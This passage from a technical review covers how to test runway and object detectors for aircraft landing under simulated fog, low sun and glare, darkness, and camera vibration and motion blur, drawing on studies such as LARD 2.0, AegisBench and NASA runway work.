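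Mohamed and Huang describe earlier generators that create patchy fog by varying β with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. In a video test, the patches should stay in place or drift between frames. If the software draws a new pattern for each frame, a runway that a real fog bank would hide for ten seconds will flicker in and out of view. A system that needs only an occasional detection will then perform better in the test than it would in real fog.

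Runway lights are harder to simulate. A lamp may be 50 times brighter than the brightest value the image can store, so the clear photograph records it as white. At 3% transmission, the real lamp would still deliver one and a half times the light needed for white. The fog equation instead reduces the stored value to 3% of white, so artificial fog hides lamps that a camera would see in real fog. Real fog also spreads a lamp's light into a glow, which the equation omits. A test of lights in fog needs a simulator that keeps each lamp's true intensity.

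### A detector under ten levels of fog

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested how fog affects the detection of drones from the ground, for example around airports. They used daytime and night videos from a public dataset. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on clear images only, then ran it on 91 separate test videos, first clear and then with ten levels of artificial fog. The typical drone in these videos is about 31 pixels across after the image is shrunk to the network's input size, roughly the height of the box around a runway at 2,500 m in LARD 2.0.

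They also trained a second copy of the detector on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. They trained each version three times from different random starting points to separate real effects from luck, and the table gives the averages. It uses the strict mAP, which is averaged over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95 (mAP@0.5:0.95). The contrast column is calculated from their fog formula for a full-size frame.

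| β | Contrast left at image centre | mAP, clear-trained | Recall, clear-trained | mAP, fog-trained | Recall, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0.567 | 0.919 | 0.515 | 0.896 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.745 | 0.496 | 0.862 |
| 0.06 | 7% | 0.278 | 0.580 | 0.482 | 0.844 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 0.188 | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.816 |
| 0.08 | 3% | 0.122 | 0.362 | 0.437 | 0.790 |
| 0.09 | 2% | 0.088 | 0.187 | 0.408 | 0.760 |
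| 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| 0.11 | 0.8% | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.314 | 0.653 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.243 | 0.536 |
| 0.13 | 0.3% | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.165 | 0.399 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.251 |

The detector trained on clear images found 92% of the drones in clear air and 38% at the third level of fog. Random variation between training runs explains little of this drop, since the standard deviation of the mAP across the three runs never exceeded about 0.02. A test with only clear air and heavy fog would have shown that the detector fails in heavy fog, but not the narrow range of fog levels in between where it stops working.

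The mAP fell fastest between β = 0.05 and 0.07, by 0.095 and then 0.090 per 0.01 of β. Between clear air and the lightest fog, at 0.05, it fell by 0.039 per 0.01. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe the loss as front-loaded, with the steepest single drop (0.194) in that first interval, but the interval is five times as wide as the others. The lightest fog had already removed nearly 90% of the contrast at the image centre, so the test contains no light fog. It would have been better to include several levels below 0.05. Finding the severity at which detection fails is a separate step that involves fitting a curve to such points.

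### What kind of failure fog causes

The boxes that the detector still got right had an average IoU of about 0.75 with the true box at every fog level. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that fog reduces detections and confidence without displacing the surviving boxes. The average is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it excludes badly placed boxes, those with an IoU below 0.5. By the third level, mAP with a minimum IoU of 0.5 had fallen by 47% and the strict mAP by 67%. If the boxes had stayed equally tight, the two scores should have fallen by more similar percentages. Pouladi and colleagues also saw the gap between the two scores widen in severe fog and took this as a sign that localisation suffers.

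For landing, an IoU of 0.75 is in any case a loose standard, and neither study measured errors in corners or position.

The two studies' results differ on false alarms. Pouladi and colleagues found that precision held fairly steady while recall fell sharply. In the ten-level test, however, precision fell from 0.971 in clear air to 0.727 at the third level, 0.339 at the fourth and 0.085 at the heaviest, where fewer than one report in ten was a drone. Precision more than halved between the third and fourth levels while recall barely changed, possibly because the scoring software used a different confidence cut-off for each level. An aircraft's detector uses a single cut-off in flight, so a landing test should fix it beforehand.

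### Why these β values are not metres

Converting with 3.0/β would put the lightest fog in the table at 60 m of visibility and the heaviest at 21 m. Neither figure means anything, because the distances behind them are invented. The dataset has no depth, so Levy Birkental and colleagues used a formula from earlier work:

d = √(longer side of the image in pixels) − 0.04ρ

where ρ is how far a pixel lies from the image centre. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, d is 43.8 in the middle and about zero in the corners. The fog is a round patch, thickest in the centre, and a drone that flies towards a corner comes out of it. Shrinking the image before adding the fog would make the same β thinner.

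They acknowledge this and tested it. Across 280,067 labelled drones, distance from the centre explained less than 1% of the variation in drone size, a rough guide to real distance. When they repeated the test with fog spread evenly at the average depth, the mAP fell along a curve of similar shape, from 0.492 at the lightest level to 0.114 at the heaviest. The round pattern therefore does not cause the collapse, but it does affect the β at which the collapse occurs. Brighter airlight made detection worse at every level they tried, and their standard value of 0.5 is darker than the real fog that Mohamed and Huang measured.

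The pattern also means that a landing engineer can't use these results to judge whether fog hides distant targets more than near ones. From clear air to the heaviest fog, mAP fell by 96.0% for small drones, 98.3% for medium ones and 97.5% for large ones, so fog seemed to affect small targets no more than large ones. In real fog, a target that looks small is usually far away and has more fog in front of it. The formula removes this link between apparent size and fog, which accounts for most of the difficulty of detecting a runway in fog.

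Ratios of β are safer to interpret than the values themselves, because doubling β always doubles the thickness of the fog at any one pixel. The detector trained on clear images had a recall of about 0.75 at β = 0.05, and the one trained on fog had about the same recall at β = 0.09. Training on fog therefore kept recall at that level in fog 1.8 times as thick, which at a fixed distance would mean a little over half the visibility.

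### Training on fog, and its price

Training on foggy images raised the drone detector's mAP from 0.088 to 0.408 at β = 0.09, the largest gain in the test, but the detector still missed three quarters of the drones at the heaviest fog level. The training also lowered mAP in clear air by 9.1%. The training and test images had the same round patch of fog at the same ten levels, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that pattern, and only a test on real fog could show how much.

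Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, asked which fog density to train on. They added fog of four densities to road images, using a network to estimate distances in metres, and trained a separate YOLOv12 detector on each density and one on clear images. Their β values of 0.03 to 0.12 correspond to optical ranges of about 100, 50, 33 and 25 m. They call 100 m "light fog", while *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) calls 300 to 500 m "heavy", so distances in metres are more reliable than these labels. The table shows mAP at a minimum IoU of 0.5 for objects within 100 m.

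| Trained on | Tested in clear air | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.424 | 0.338 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| 100 m | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| 50 m | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.358 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| 33 m | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.324 | 0.295 |
| 25 m | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.265 |

The detector trained on the thickest fog did no better in that fog than any of the other three fog-trained detectors. Its score in clear air also fell by 37%, compared with 4% for the detector trained at 100 m visibility. Images at 25 m visibility probably contain too little for a network to learn from. Chaar and Weidl report no repeated training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise, but this pattern is much too large to be noise.

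The performance of the detector trained on clear images fell more gradually here than in the drone test. One likely reason is that a street scene contains objects at many distances, and the nearest stay visible after fog hides the rest. A single approach image shows one runway at one distance, so runway detection will probably fail more abruptly.

A mixture of fog densities seems the sensible choice for training. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on road images with optical ranges from 50 to 300 m. Detectors trained on 75% of the images with this mixture performed as well, within statistical error, as those trained on the full set at a constant 150 m.

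The alternative is to leave the detector unchanged and first remove haze from the image with software. Pouladi and colleagues tried both. Dehazing helped detectors trained only on clear images. In one video at moderate fog, it raised one detector's tracking score (1 is perfect) from 0.265 to 0.988. It added little for detectors already trained on fog, and sometimes did harm. In the heaviest fog of the same video, it cut the score of one such detector from 0.578 to 0.108. If an aircraft carries dehazing software, the tester should add the fog before that software runs and score the final output.

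## Testing in low sun, glare and darkness

A low sun does much of its damage inside the camera, in the lens, the exposure control and the sensor, whereas fog changes the light before it reaches the camera. Making an image brighter or darker doesn't reproduce this damage, because it multiplies every pixel value by the same number, so the runway keeps its contrast with the grass and the noise scales with the picture. A sunset combines several effects that behave differently, and a tester who can switch each one on separately will learn which of them makes the detector fail.

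### The sun in the frame

The brightest part of a natural scene can be more than 100,000 times as bright as the darkest, according to *Smart Cameras* (2020). An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels. Pixels saturate, or come out white, when they receive more light than the sensor can record. The sun's disc is about half a degree across, or 8 pixels in a LARD 2.0 image, but the sky around it often saturates too.

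If the sun's pixels are already at the maximum value in a stored image, halving the image's values turns the sun grey, but a real camera at half the exposure would still record it as white. To reproduce this saturation, the tester needs to take true light intensities from a simulator, scale them by the exposure and cap them at the sensor's maximum.

The lens also scatters some sunlight across the whole picture. Unlike the effect of fog, this does not get stronger with distance. Suppose a pixel on the runway collects 1,000 electrons and one on the grass collects 600, and scattered sunlight adds 3,000 to both. The difference is still 400, but the runway is now only 11% brighter than the grass instead of 67%. Random noise is about the square root of the count, so on the runway it rises from 32 electrons to 63. Software can subtract the scattered light and restore the contrast, but the extra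 noise remains.

A bright source such as the sun can cause flare even when it is just outside the frame, according to *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency vehicle lights affect driver-assistance cameras. Manufacturing flaws and fine scratches from everyday use are among the causes of flare, so a test with a new, clean lens may overstate how well the system will perform in service.

Many testers paste a ready-made picture of flare onto a photograph. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) says that one collection of these pictures, Flare7K++, adds valuable realism to driving tests. *ISETHDR* (2024) objects that a pasted flare may not match the intensity of the light source, which at night can be 10,000 to a million times as bright as the dark parts of the scene. It recommends convolution, which replaces each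 point in the scene with the pattern the lens makes from a single point of light, scaled by the brightness of the point being replaced. For a source as small as the sun, a pasted pattern could come close to the same result if the tester scaled it correctly and worked with true light intensities, but ordinary photographs don't contain the information needed to do either.

Convolution with one fixed pattern can't reproduce ghosts, the coloured spots that appear when light bounces between lens surfaces. In a symmetrical lens, ghosts lie on the line from the sun through the centre of the image, and many move in the opposite direction to the sun, so the tester has to trace rays through a model of the lens. Ghosts matter for landing because the runway is also near the centre of the image. With a level camera on a 3° descent path, the threshold is only about 46 pixels below the centre.

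*FlareX* (2025), a dataset for training software to remove flare, combines flat synthetic flares with flares rendered in three dimensions. Researchers usually judge such software by how the cleaned picture looks. *PaniCar* points out that earlier flare studies mostly measured image quality, often using street lamps and single frames, and paid little attention to how flare affects object detectors.

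### Exposure and noise

Automatic exposure usually adjusts the camera to keep the picture's average brightness steady. When a bright sky enters the frame, the camera lets in less light and the runway gets darker. *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) reports this effect in a pedestrian detection test, where automatic exposure protected the sky from saturation but lost detail in the dark areas. A fixed exposure, set manually at 14:00, also lost the dark areas as the light changed.

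If a sensor pixel collects N photons, the noise is about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N, and a quarter of the light gives half the ratio. If automatic exposure cuts the light to a quarter in the example above, the difference between runway and grass drops from 400 electrons to 100. The runway pixel now collects 1,000 electrons in total, three quarters of them from scattered sunlight, with noise of 32. The difference falls from about 13 times the noise before the sun appeared to about 3 times.

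Darkening a finished photograph leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, so the result is dark but unrealistically clean. The tester should convert the pixel values back to linear light, apply the camera's own exposure rule, add photon noise and read noise from the electronics, and only then cut off the brightest values and re-encode the image. Scattered light and ghosts must be added before the exposure step, because they affect what the camera measures. Video is better than single frames for this test, because exposure takes time to settle after the aircraft turns towards the sun.

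Noise should hide distant runways first. In the geometry of LARD 2.0, a 45 m wide runway covers roughly 90 pixels at 6,000 m and 6,900 at 280 m. A detector that averaged perfectly over the runway would need about 75 times less light at the shorter distance. Real networks average less well, but a darkness limit, like a blur limit, still means little without a distance.

### Shadows and colour

A tree or building 20 m tall casts a shadow 20 m long when the sun is 45° up and 229 m long when it is 5° up. A shadow that long can cross a runway, and its edge can look like a runway edge. Changing the brightness of the whole image won't reproduce this, because a shadow darkens only parts of the scene. The tester needs a simulator that calculates shadows from the sun's position.

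The scenario files that Bougacha and colleagues use to generate LARD 2.0 contain a date and time for each camera pose. A tester can therefore keep the pose fixed and change the hour in X-Plane or Flight Simulator, where the lighting is adjustable. The virtual globes are unsuitable for this test because the shadows in their satellite photographs can't be changed.

Low sunlight is also redder, because the air scatters away much of the blue. Testers can roughly imitate this by raising an image's red values and lowering its blue ones. This method gets shadows wrong, because most of the light there comes from the blue sky. It also leaves out the camera's automatic white balance, which may cancel part of the colour shift. A simulator that adjusts the colour of sun and sky together handles shadows better, but the tester still has to add the white balance.

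### Choosing the sun's position

Two angles describe each test case: the sun's elevation above the horizon and its azimuth (compass direction) relative to the direction in which the camera points. "Sunset" alone doesn't specify the second. At sunset, the angle A between the sun and true north follows from

cos A = sin δ / cos φ

where φ is the latitude and δ the sun's declination, which swings between −23.4° and +23.4° over the year. At Toulouse (43.6° N), the sunset moves from 237° in midwinter to 303° in midsummer.

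Runway numbers are magnetic headings rounded to the nearest 10°, so they are too coarse for this comparison. Coordinates for the approach to runway 32L at Toulouse, published by Service de l'Information Aéronautique (2025), give a true heading of 323°. The midsummer sun sets 20° to the left of that heading. A 60° field of view extends 30° to each side, so the setting sun is in the camera's frame. The table covers this approach and the one from the opposite end, for a level camera pointed along the runway.

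| Approach towards | Time | Sun relative to the camera | In the frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323° | Midsummer sunset | 20° left, on the horizon | Yes, for about the last hour |
| 323° | Equinox sunset | 53° left | No |
| 323° | Midwinter sunset | 86° left | No, but shadows fall across the runway |
| 143° | Midwinter sunrise | 20° left, on the horizon | Yes, for almost four hours |
| 143° | 1 h 45 min after midwinter sunrise | Straight ahead, 14° up | Yes |
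| 143° | Midsummer sunset | 160° right, behind the aircraft | No |

The worst case at Toulouse is a winter morning, which a test plan covering only sunsets would miss. The winter sun passes directly above the line of the runway and stays in the picture until nearly noon, whereas the summer sun drops into the left of the picture shortly before it sets.

The aircraft's heading also affects where the sun appears in the picture. LARD 2.0's yaw limits allow an aircraft to point 20° to the left of runway 32L, which at midsummer sunset would put the sun in the middle of the picture and the runway off to the right.

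A reasonable starting grid has sun elevations of 0°, 5°, 10°, 20° and 45°, and azimuths of 0°, 20°, 35°, 90° and 180° from the camera's direction. At 35° the sun is just outside a 60° field of view, where it can still cause flare. Adding one twilight case makes 26 settings per pose, minus those that never occur at the airports in question. An automated search can then be used to look for worse sun positions between the grid points.

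### Search-and-rescue detectors in fading light

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, measured how fading light affects detectors that find missing people in drone images. They trained three detectors on each of two datasets. HERIDAL has large photographs of wilderness taken from high up, with 337 people in 101 test images. SARD has smaller frames from lower-flying drones, with 1,097 people in 862 test images. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLOv11, which does both in one pass; and RT-DETR, which is based on a transformer.

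Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated darkness by converting each image to approximately linear light, reducing the light to 33%, 13% or 4.5% of its original level, shifting the colour slightly towards blue and adding noise. These reductions are losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. They compare the darkest level to dim dusk. They chose each detector's confidence cut-off on clear images and kept it fixed. The mAP columns use a minimum IoU of 0.5.

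| Detector | Recall, clear | 33% light | 13% | 4.5% | mAP, clear | 33% light | 13% | 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HERIDAL** | | | | | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.537 | 0.176 | 0.010 |
| RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.835 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 | 0.803 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| **SARD** | | | | | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.896 | 0.546 | 0.142 | 0 |
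| RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.929 | 0.421 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.928 | 0.247 | 0.018 | 0 |

At the darkest level, no detector found anyone. Two more training runs of YOLOv11 on SARD, from different random starting points, gave the same result.

A badly placed confidence cut-off does not explain the recall of zero at 4.5% light. If the detector had still ranked people above the background, but with confidences just too low to report, mAP would have stayed high because it covers all cut-offs. Instead, it never exceeded 0.010. In milder darkness, the cut-off did contribute to the loss of recall. At 33% light on SARD, RT-DETR kept 45% of its mAP but only 29% of its recall.

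On SARD, YOLOv11 detected 202 people in both the clear images and the same images at 33% light. That number fell to 8 at 13% light and to none at 4.5%. Most of the boxes that remained stayed on the person, and the other detections disappeared. An operator would not notice these failures, because the detector shows no boxes both when it misses everyone and when nobody is in the frame.

### Detector limit or sensor limit

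A better detector might find more people in dark images if the images still contain enough information. Otherwise, only a better sensor will help. The detector was clearly the problem at 33% light on HERIDAL, where RT-DETR found no one and Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the same images.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the SARD detectors with added images at 33% and 13% light, but none at 4.5%, the darkest level. Recall at 4.5% then rose from zero to 0.188 for YOLOv11, 0.121 for Faster R-CNN and 0.059 for RT-DETR. The darkest images must therefore contain some usable information, and the detectors originally scored zero at least partly because they lacked dark training images.

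The recovery was probably larger than these figures indicate. YOLOv11's mAP at 4.5% light rose to 0.368. Since average precision can't exceed the highest recall at any cut-off, at least 37% of the people were among its candidate boxes, about twice as many as it reported. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss the sensor causes. Training a detector on images at 4.5% light would test this more directly. If the detector still failed, a sensor limit would become more likely.

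Retraining also affected recall in other degraded conditions, such as smoke and rain. Across 24 of these conditions, average recall fell by 0.043 for RT-DETR and 0.019 for YOLOv11, but rose by 0.037 for Faster R-CNN. Part of that rise may come from lowering Faster R-CNN's cut-off from 0.96 to 0.65 after retraining.

The simulated darkness may not closely resemble real dusk. On a scale where white is 1, the darkest setting reduces white to 0.045 and adds read noise with a standard deviation of 0.028, so the signal from even a white shirt is only 1.6 times the noise. In a real camera whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons, the same shirt would give 450 electrons per pixel with photon noise of about 21 electrons, so the signal would be about 21 times the noise. The simulated sensor is therefore far noisier than a good daylight camera would be at the same light level. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list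 as an open question whether the dimming, the noise or the colour shift caused the collapse.

The SARD-trained YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night images from another drone dataset, and 4 after retraining on simulated darkness. This shows that success on simulated darkness can fail to carry over to real night images. The test doesn't establish that darkness caused the misses, because the images were city scenes under artificial light, which differ from SARD in more than darkness, and there was no daytime comparison.

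### Glare, false alarms and colour

AegisBench also simulates sunlight glinting off water by covering up to 18% of the image with white patches and adding a soft glow around them. On SARD, the strongest setting lowered recall from about 0.89 to between 0.63 and 0.67, though some of the missed people were probably hidden under the patches. For Faster R-CNN, false detections rose from 33 to 655, and precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513. A landing test in low sun should measure false detections as well as recall, especially on wet surfaces, where a detector could score a glinting taxiway higher than the runway.

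The benchmark has no sunset setting, but its simulated firelight suggests how a colour shift might affect detection. The strongest version raises red by 30%, lowers blue by 30% and adds an orange haze that lets 58% of the light through. With this version, YOLOv11's recall on SARD fell to 0.099, compared with 0.667 in grey smoke that let only 45% of the light through. The two hazes also differ in brightness and patchiness, so colour may not explain the whole gap. Faster R-CNN's recall fell much less in the firelight, to 0.407, so testers can't assume that a tint is harmless or that it affects every detector equally.

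Experimenters can also produce glare physically. In *Vision-based Quadrotor Landing Tests on a Large Stochastic Platform under Degraded Visibility* (2026), a small drone landed on a platform moving like a ship's deck while the experimenters added low light, glare and other disturbances step by step. It landed in every scenario, with tracking errors of up to 14% of the drone's footprint. This is weak evidence about the start of a runway approach, because a runway 6,000 m from an airliner appears much smaller in the image than a deck just below a drone.

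### Runways by day and by night

In *Machine Vision Identification of Airport Runways With Visible and Infrared Videos*, NASA researchers Moore, Schubert and colleagues (2016) tried to recognise runways across changes in lighting, using 19 recordings of approaches to nine runways. Their software picked out distinctive points in stored pictures of each approach and searched for the same points in each video frame, rather than learning what runways look like. It identified the runway with a probability above 90% when the stored pictures came from the same recording as the video frames.

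Recognising a runway from a different recording was harder. With visible-light cameras, it worked only when both recordings had the same lighting, day or night, and visibility was good. The evidence is thin, because only one runway, at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had visible-light recordings from both day and night. The daytime one was in fog and snow, so the weather could also explain the failure. No runway had two visible-light recordings at night. In *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the work, Schubert, Moore and colleagues expected night recordings to match each other but could not prove it. Moore and colleagues call their conclusions about repeated recognition tentative.

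Night also slowed the matching, typically by a factor of five, because the software detected false features in the noise of dark areas. None of the recordings was from dawn or dusk, and Schubert and colleagues list the effect of long shadows as untested. They had simulator footage from different times of day, but most of its buildings were painted flat on the ground, so it would be a poor source of realistic shadows.

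A modern network can learn to recognize a runway both by day and at night. Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* explains that at night the runway lights are visible instead of the painted edges, and that the lights in front of the runway come in many patterns. The Airbus team trained one network on real and synthetic images from both day and night, and reports that it handles both. The post gives no failure rates and lists sun flare among the conditions to tackle next.

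Acubed's *Data Diversity for Machine Learning and AI* (2021) describes test flights that collected images at night, into the sun and under low cloud, and says that these images put extra strain on labelling. The programme has since gathered images at more than 100 US airports. Night tests need real night images or a simulator with realistic lamps, because a darkened daytime photograph shows faint painted edges and no runway lights.

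## Testing under camera shake and motion blur

Camera shake moves the runway within the image, while fog and darkness make it fainter. This movement affects a landing system in four ways, which need separate tests because they disturb different parts of the pipeline.

| Effect | Time scale | What happens in the image | What it disturbs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | One exposure, a few milliseconds | Edges smear | Detector and corner network |
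| Skew | One sensor readout, tens of milliseconds | Rows shift relative to each other | Position calculation |
| Jumps | The gap between two frames | The runway changes place | Tracker or filter |
| Slow attitude changes | Seconds | The runway drifts, tilts or leaves the frame | Detector |

Slow changes in the aircraft's attitude cause very little blur, but they move the runway within the image. An aircraft that pitches 3° up and down every five seconds turns at up to 3.8° per second. In a LARD 2.0 image, that smears the runway by 0.3 pixels during a 5 ms exposure but moves it 46 pixels each way. With a long lens, the runway can leave the frame altogether. The camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated covers only about 15° to each side, while LARD 2.0 allows 24° of yaw. Sharp images at different attitudes are enough to test the effect of this movement, and Theau and Ducoffe used them to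 search for the worst roll angle.

### Calculating the blur

A camera that turns at a steady rate ω during an exposure T turns through an angle of ωT. Near the image centre, this smears each point over

blur length = ω × T × F

where F is the focal length in pixels and ω is in radians per second. At 5° per second, with a 5 ms exposure and a focal length of 887 pixels, the blur is 0.4 pixels. Flying forward adds little. At 70 m/s, an aircraft covers 35 cm in 5 ms, which moves the runway's near corners by about 0.15 pixels at 280 m and much less further out.

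Vibration reverses direction many times a second. If the camera's angle follows A sin(2πft), with amplitude A and frequency f, it turns fastest as it swings through its middle position. The worst exposure is therefore centred on that moment and runs from −A sin(πfT) to +A sin(πfT), which gives

largest sweep = 2A sin(πfT), for T up to half a period

With A in radians, multiplying the sweep by F gives the blur in pixels. For an amplitude of 0.1° at 50 Hz and an exposure of 5 ms, πfT is π/4, the sweep is 0.0025 radians and the blur is 2.2 pixels. At 6,000 m the runway is 7 pixels wide, so the blur is about a third of its width, but at 280 m it is less than 2%. A longer lens does not improve the ratio, because it magnifies the blur and the runway equally.

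During an exposure centred on the end of a swing, where the camera briefly stops, the image moves only A(1 − cos(πfT)), or 0.45 pixels in this example. The same vibration can therefore blur one frame five times as much as another. At 25 frames per second, a 50 Hz vibration completes exactly two cycles per frame, so every exposure falls on the same part of the swing, and a whole video can be sharp or blurred by chance. Testers should repeat the run with the vibration starting at different points in its cycle.

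The effect of shake also depends on its direction. Yaw smears the distant runway across its 7-pixel width, and pitch smears it along its 16-pixel height. Roll turns the picture about its centre, which is close to the runway, so the same sweep in roll smears the threshold by only 0.1 pixels. Sideways blur of 2.2 pixels softens the runway's edges but doesn't change the contrast in the middle, which starts to drop only when the blur is longer than the runway is wide. A 14-pixel blur would halve that contrast. As blur increases, it should therefore make corner placement less accurate before it causes missed runways.

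### Blur in low light

In low light, a camera raises its gain, lengthens its exposure, or both. Higher gain amplifies noise but adds no blur. A longer exposure collects more light, but the camera moves more during it, which increases blur. The table gives the largest blur, in pixels, for a focal length of 887 pixels.

| Exposure | Steady turn, 5° per second | 0.1° at 5 Hz | 0.1° at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
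| 1 ms | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5 ms | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 ms | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 30 ms | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Blur from 50 Hz shake stops growing once the exposure reaches 10 ms, which covers a full swing from one side to the other, while blur from a steady turn keeps growing with longer exposures. A test that only darkens sharp daytime images omits this blur, so the tester should take the exposure time at each light level from the camera's exposure rule and calculate the blur from it.

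A detector can perform poorly when objects move across the image in low light. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, analysed 53,091 labelled objects filmed from a car. In low light, a YOLOv8 detector using an ordinary colour camera found 43% of medium-sized objects that were nearly still in the image, but only 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels per frame. At 30 frames per second, an object moving that fast smears over at least 6 pixels in a 10 ms exposure.

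Blur may not explain the whole difference, because fast objects in a driving video also tend to be close to the car or near the edge of the picture. Fast objects were still detected poorly in good light, but that group contained only 114 of them. Feng and Zhou also darkened the same scenes artificially, which removes differences between scenes, but they simulated noise and gain without lengthening the exposure. Their results therefore don't isolate the effect of blur.

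They compared the colour camera with an event camera, which avoids exposure blur because each pixel records changes in brightness as they happen. The best event-based detector found 39% to 60% of the fast objects, compared with 11% to 19% for the colour camera. In poor light, annotators drew the ground-truth boxes on images reconstructed from the event camera's data. This kept objects in the test that did not show up in the colour images, but it may also have slightly favoured the event-based detectors.

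### Skew from a rolling shutter

Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row. If the camera turns during the readout, each row shows the scene from a slightly different angle. *Correction of the influence of rolling shutter detectors on determining the velocity* (2026), a study of cameras that film meteors, measured readout times of about 14 to 39 ms per frame.

When a sensor reads an image row by row, camera shake skews the runway only by as much as the camera moves while the sensor reads the rows that contain it. Suppose a sensor reads 1,024 rows in 30 ms while the camera shakes from side to side by 0.1° at 50 Hz. At 6,000 m, the runway covers 16 rows, which take 0.5 ms to read, so its far end shifts about 0.2 pixels sideways relative to its near end. At 280 m, it covers 89 rows and the shift is 1.2 pixels.

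Rolling-shutter skew makes a runway look as if it were seen from one side. If the position calculation attributes all the skew to a sideways offset, the error is about 5 m at 6,000 m, 2 m at 2,500 m and 0.4 m at 280 m. Vertical shaking stretches or squashes the runway by up to 1.4%, which distorts the height and distance estimates. These errors are modest compared with the protection levels that Bruvik and colleagues calculated, but they grow with the vibration. The distortion would barely change recall or IoU, so a test of skew has to measure errors in the corners or position. Published tests of detectors under this kind of skew are hard to find.

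Testers can add skew to an image by reversing a method for removing it. *GaVS* (2025) describes video stabilization software that divides each frame into blocks of rows, calculates the camera's orientation for each block from gyroscope data, and warps the blocks to a common orientation. Applying the opposite warps to a sharp image adds the skew that the recorded vibration would have caused.

### From recorded vibration to a blurred image

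Testers should use vibration recorded from the real camera on its real mount, with the engines, flaps and landing gear set as they are on approach. *Panoramic Multimodal Semantic Occupancy Prediction for Quadruped Robots* (2026), which recorded a walking robot's vertical acceleration alongside its blurred images, is a partial model. For a distant runway, rotation matters far more than straight-line movement. Moving the camera half a millimetre sideways shifts a runway 280 m away by only 0.002 pixels in the image. The tester therefore needs a gyroscope fixed to the camera, taking well over 400 readings per second to capture vibration up to 200 Hz.

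The simplest way to apply the recorded camera angles is with a blur kernel, a small grid of weights that spreads each pixel over its neighbours. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) tested a robot's obstacle detector with kernels of set size and direction. A straight kernel with equal weights suits a camera that is turning steadily, but a vibrating camera spends more time near the ends of its swing, so an exposure that covers a full cycle can show each edge twice. The tester can build the right kernel by plotting where the recorded angles put a single point at many moments during the exposure.

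The tester can render the scene along a camera path to reproduce roll, skew or a sequence of frames, which a single kernel for the whole image cannot do. Bougacha and colleagues' generator for LARD 2.0 accepts any list of camera poses, including flight paths converted from ADS-B, the position reports that aircraft broadcast. ADS-B does not record vibration, so the tester adds the gyroscope data to the path, renders perhaps ten poses within each exposure, and averages the images.

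*Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) simulated ten-second exposures by averaging 150 video frames. It also tested real long exposures as a check, because the averaged frames gave a smoother signal than a real camera does.

Three details can spoil the result:

- The averaging has to use linear light, or bright runway lamps will leave streaks that are too faint.
- Averaging smooths out the original picture's noise, so the tester must add sensor noise afterwards.
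- The label must mark the runway's average position during the exposure. If it marks one end of a 2.2-pixel smear, a perfectly centred box at 6,000 m will have an IoU of only about 0.72.

*UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) reports that sharpening drone video with software improves detection. If an aircraft carries such software, testers add blur to the video before the software runs, as with dehazing.

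### Shaking the real camera

A shaker table tests effects that a blur kernel leaves out, such as a lens moving inside its housing. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) vibrated a webcam at up to 200 Hz while it filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, and ran the YOLO11 detector on the video. The share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10% in two bands, 20–30 Hz and 155–180 Hz. These bands probably match the camera's resonances, the frequencies at which a small push produces a large movement.

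The measure counts only boxes the detector drew, so it may understate the loss. The experiment also covered just one webcam model, but it shows why a test at a single frequency can miss the worst case. A tester should sweep the frequency in small steps and then test longer at each resonance.

Passing a standard vibration test does not show that detection works during vibration. Luxonis' *Vibration Tolerance* reports that the camera maker shook its cameras from 5 to 200 Hz with an acceleration of 50 m/s², and checked focus, camera angles and depth accuracy before and after. The cameras passed if their angles had changed by less than 0.5°. In a landing system that takes the aircraft's orientation from another instrument, a camera misaligned by 0.5° would shift the aircraft's estimated position by 17 m at a distance of 2 km.

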